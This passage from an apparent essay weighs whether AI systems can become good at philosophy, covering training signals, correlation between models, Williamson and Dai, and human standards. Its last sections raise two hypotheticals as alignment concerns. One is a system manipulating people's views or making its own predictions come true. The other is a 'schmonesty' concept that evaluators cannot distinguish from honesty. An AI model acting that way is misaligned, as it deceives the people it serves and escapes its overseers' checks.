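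The correlation probably also differs from one rule to another. Avoiding contradictions is likely to help everywhere. But two systems could reason identically about planets and elections while one gives great weight to intuitions about moral cases and the other gives them almost none. They might disagree about whether to push the hiker in front of the boxcar, but they would earn the same score on every checkable question, so comparing their scores would give no reason to prefer either.

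Bentham's Bulldog raises a similar worry, that being right about morality may depend on starting with the right intuitions. The reply is that a superintelligent system should at least be free of common human biases, such as failing to grasp the scale of a problem. That would remove some mistakes, but it would not help the two imaginary systems agree, because neither has made a mistake that anyone knows how to identify.

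### Competence by default

Developers may not need a special plan if philosophical ability comes with general intelligence. Bentham's Bulldog compares AI training with evolution, which selected people for having descendants, not for understanding free will. People became good at general reasoning, which they could then use for philosophy. AI developers want their systems to think clearly about important subjects, so they should be able to do at least as well as evolution did.

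The analogy assumes that humans have acquired philosophical knowledge. Some examples are hard to deny, such as the knowledge that the universe did not begin five minutes ago complete with false memories. Others are contentious, such as the answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem. In this problem, somebody wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, without remembering any earlier waking, and the question is how likely she should think heads is when she wakes. Bentham's Bulldog claims to know that the answer is one third. A reader of *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) mentions stubborn attachment to that same answer as a case of philosophers getting stuck. If humans have mostly acquired the uncontroversial kind of knowledge, the analogy gives little reason to expect AI systems to go further.

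Bentham's Bulldog also admits that general reasoning might only make a system's beliefs more coherent, and leave its mistaken premises in place.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who writes about the transition to advanced AI, distinguishes weak from strong philosophical competence. Weak competence is skill with complex questions that have empirical answers nobody can yet test, where thinking clearly leads to better predictions. One such question is whether a new AI system would do something that its users later regarded as terrible. Strong competence extends to every philosophical question, including those about the nature of morality that seem to have no empirical side.

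Cotton-Barratt expects AI systems to have a degree of weak competence by the time they approach strong superintelligence. Weak competence would be useful for many tasks, and developers can select for it by setting small problems whose answers they know but the system has to work out philosophically. He thinks strong competence might develop from weak competence, but he is quite worried that it won't. The distinction also matters for Shulman's plan, because the questions developers would use to compare the constitutions can reveal only weak competence.

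### Agreement between systems

Bentham's Bulldog suggests trusting AI systems on questions where different systems, or different plans, reach similar answers. But leading models learn from much the same books and websites, and then from similar human judgments.

Suppose *n* systems each estimate how probable it is that some philosophical theory is true, and their errors have an average correlation of *ρ*. Their average is then about as informative as that of

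*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

systems with unrelated errors. If *ρ* is 0.6, ten systems are worth about 1.6 independent ones, and a thousand are worth only about 1.7. Nobody has measured *ρ* for philosophy. For a verdict that the textbooks repeat, such as the one about the fake barns, it is probably close to 1.

If AI systems agreed on a conclusion that is rare in their training texts, their agreement would be stronger evidence for it than agreement on a common one, particularly if the systems had been trained on writings from different traditions. Disagreement can be useful too. If two capable systems trained on the same texts contradict each other, at least one is wrong, assuming the question has an answer, and philosophers can look for the step where their reasoning diverged.

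A participant in the discussion of Wei Dai's *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) proposed a more careful way to rely on agreement. Researchers would build many models of philosophical reasoning, compare them with each other and with human reasoning kept out of their training, and act only on answers that most of the models rated acceptable. The reply was that all the models might fail on a class of problems that nobody had thought of and so nobody would know to test.

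### Whether philosophy is like science

AI systems already do a great deal of mathematics and some science, so how well they could do philosophy depends heavily on how much it differs from those fields. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* sets out Williamson's view that it does not differ much. He regards philosophy as a non-natural science, like mathematics. In his view, its methods differ from those of other sciences no more than theirs differ from one another, and thousands of researchers advance it in small steps. If he is right, systems that can automate the other sciences should be able to automate philosophy, and developers could set many copies to work on small problems at once.

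The post quotes a 2023 objection from Dai, who argues that people understand how science works much better than how philosophy works, and that their methods look different, at least superficially. He therefore finds it suspicious that the same AI techniques should happen to suit both. The post tentatively concludes that Dai is more likely to be right than Williamson.

One commenter adds that philosophy has nothing remotely like the accounts, however imperfect, that mathematics and science have of how to reason. Mathematics has logic and set theory, and science has Solomonoff induction, a mathematical rule for making predictions that considers every hypothesis a computer could express and favours the simpler ones. Another reader argues that mathematicians can define a point and move on, whereas philosophers have to study how people form concepts, and must use concepts to do it.

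Even if Williamson is right about methods, it doesn't follow that AI systems will soon be good at philosophy. Training depends on verdicts, and fields with similar methods can differ greatly in how often verdicts are available. Consistent with this, the areas Strohmaier considers most promising are decision theory, formal epistemology and axiomatic metaphysics, where AI systems could formalize published theories and search them for counterexamples. In other areas, he expects AI systems to map which combinations of views someone could reasonably hold, which would be valuable but would not show which combination is true.

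On Williamson's view, theoretical physics may be closer to philosophy than to experimental physics, so AI systems should improve at philosophy about as fast as they improve at the parts of physics that experiments cannot yet test. If they became very good at that kind of physics but still produced mediocre philosophy, Dai's suspicion would look justified.

### Looking for a theory of philosophical reasoning first

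Dai wants to understand philosophical reasoning before training machines to do it, partly because of his view of what philosophy is. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, he describes philosophy as a slow but very general way of dealing with questions for which people have no established method. He compares it to a computer that may revise its answer any number of times. The computer has solved a problem if it eventually settles on the right answer, but observers can never be sure that it will not revise again.

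Dai divides philosophical work into three parts. Philosophers propose ideas and arguments, they evaluate them, and what they have considered gradually changes how they do both. Developers might train a model to imitate the evaluations and then search for the arguments it rates most highly. Dai sees no reason to be confident that such a system would reach the same conclusions as human philosophers, because it leaves out the other two parts. When he wrote, there was little data on how philosophers come up with ideas, and the gradual changes happen in their heads, where others can't see them.

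Part of this is out of date, because current models propose plenty of arguments, some of which interest referees. The unseen changes in how philosophers think are still a problem. After reading Gettier, a philosopher may look at every definition differently for the rest of her career, but only a few of the results will appear in her papers.

Dai wants an understanding of philosophy at least as good as the one people now have of mathematics or science. It might let developers tell that a system was reasoning well without having to judge its conclusions, much as rules of proof let a program check a theorem that its programmer could not have proved. Pensatura, a prototype that Clay is developing with Caleb Ontiveros, is a small step in this direction (Clay, 2026, *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us*). For every argument, the system records the premises and a separate claim about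 how they support the conclusion, and people or AI systems can object to either. It uses Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, on the arguments it can formalise. This makes it easier to find where an argument fails, but doesn't determine which premises to accept.

A theory of philosophical reasoning would itself be philosophy, so nobody could check it against ground truth either. The history of logic suggests that philosophers could still develop a usable one. They began by arguing about what makes an argument good, and ended up with rules that anyone can apply. But modern logic came more than two thousand years after Aristotle's, and AI developers will not wait that long for a theory of philosophical reasoning.

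Few people are working on such a theory. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), Dai wrote that he was not making much progress alone and that virtually nobody else was interested. An acquaintance of his had an unpublished idea for making AI systems philosophically competent and was fairly sure it would work, but was too busy to write it up.

A reader who was building a company replied that people reason badly in long abstract chains and need regular contact with reality, so Dai would learn more by creating an institution. When someone asked which philosophical questions this had clarified, the reader mentioned practical decision-making and their own values. Those are real gains, but building a successful company would not show whether the mind is physical.

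### If the right standard is human

Most of these proposals treat philosophy as a search for truths that do not depend on who is searching. Carlsmith doubts that all of philosophy is like this. He thinks the important task is often to extend a familiar concept to an unfamiliar case. For example, people who agree that cruelty to dogs is wrong may wonder whether it is wrong to use pigs in medical experiments. Several ways of extending their moral views to pigs may be equally correct, but these people might still care very much that an AI system does it their way, even if they cannot describe what their way is. Training such a system would then be more like raising it in a culture than teaching it chemistry.

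The philosopher Daniel Kaufman writes in *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers* that philosophy resembles literature more than science. He thinks an AI system cannot help people understand beauty or obligation, because these presuppose feelings that it lacks. A reader replied that much of current philosophy consists of testing variants of a theory against objections, and that AI systems will probably excel at this whether or not they have feelings.

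Carlsmith separates the capability to do human-like philosophy from the disposition to do it. He expects sufficiently advanced systems to have the capability, since they would know better than people do how people would extend their concepts, but getting them to use it is harder. He imagines a system with a concept he calls "schmonesty", which matches the human concept of honesty in ordinary cases but differs in strange ones. Judges who see only ordinary cases would therefore give the same marks to a system with either concept.

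Under a human standard, success at physics and forecasting would be little evidence that a system extends the concept of honesty as people would, so Shulman's plan would be much less appealing. Learning from human texts would become more valuable, because the texts are evidence of that standard.

If the truth in some area depends on people's attitudes, developers might also get some of the direct feedback that philosophy otherwise lacks, because, as Bentham's Bulldog points out, one can check what people would care about under given conditions. A system could predict what each of a hundred people will think about experiments on pigs after a month of reading and discussion, and researchers could score the predictions using the Brier score, a measure of forecast accuracy. The results would arrive within weeks and would not depend on any philosopher's opinion of the system.

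However, a month is short, and people's considered views can depend on the order in which they see the cases. People who reflect carefully may also reach different views, so developers would have to decide whose reflection counts. And a capable system could make its predictions come true by influencing what people read.

Carlsmith's main example is manipulation, where the last of these problems is hardest to avoid. If a system asks people whether some way of influencing them is acceptable, it may be able to predict that they will say yes after one explanation and no after another. Its choice of explanation could then itself be manipulative. Carlsmith thinks people can leave many philosophical questions until they have trustworthy AI systems to help. He worries that the question of what counts as manipulation is more urgent, because the systems that help will already be in a position to manipulate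 them.
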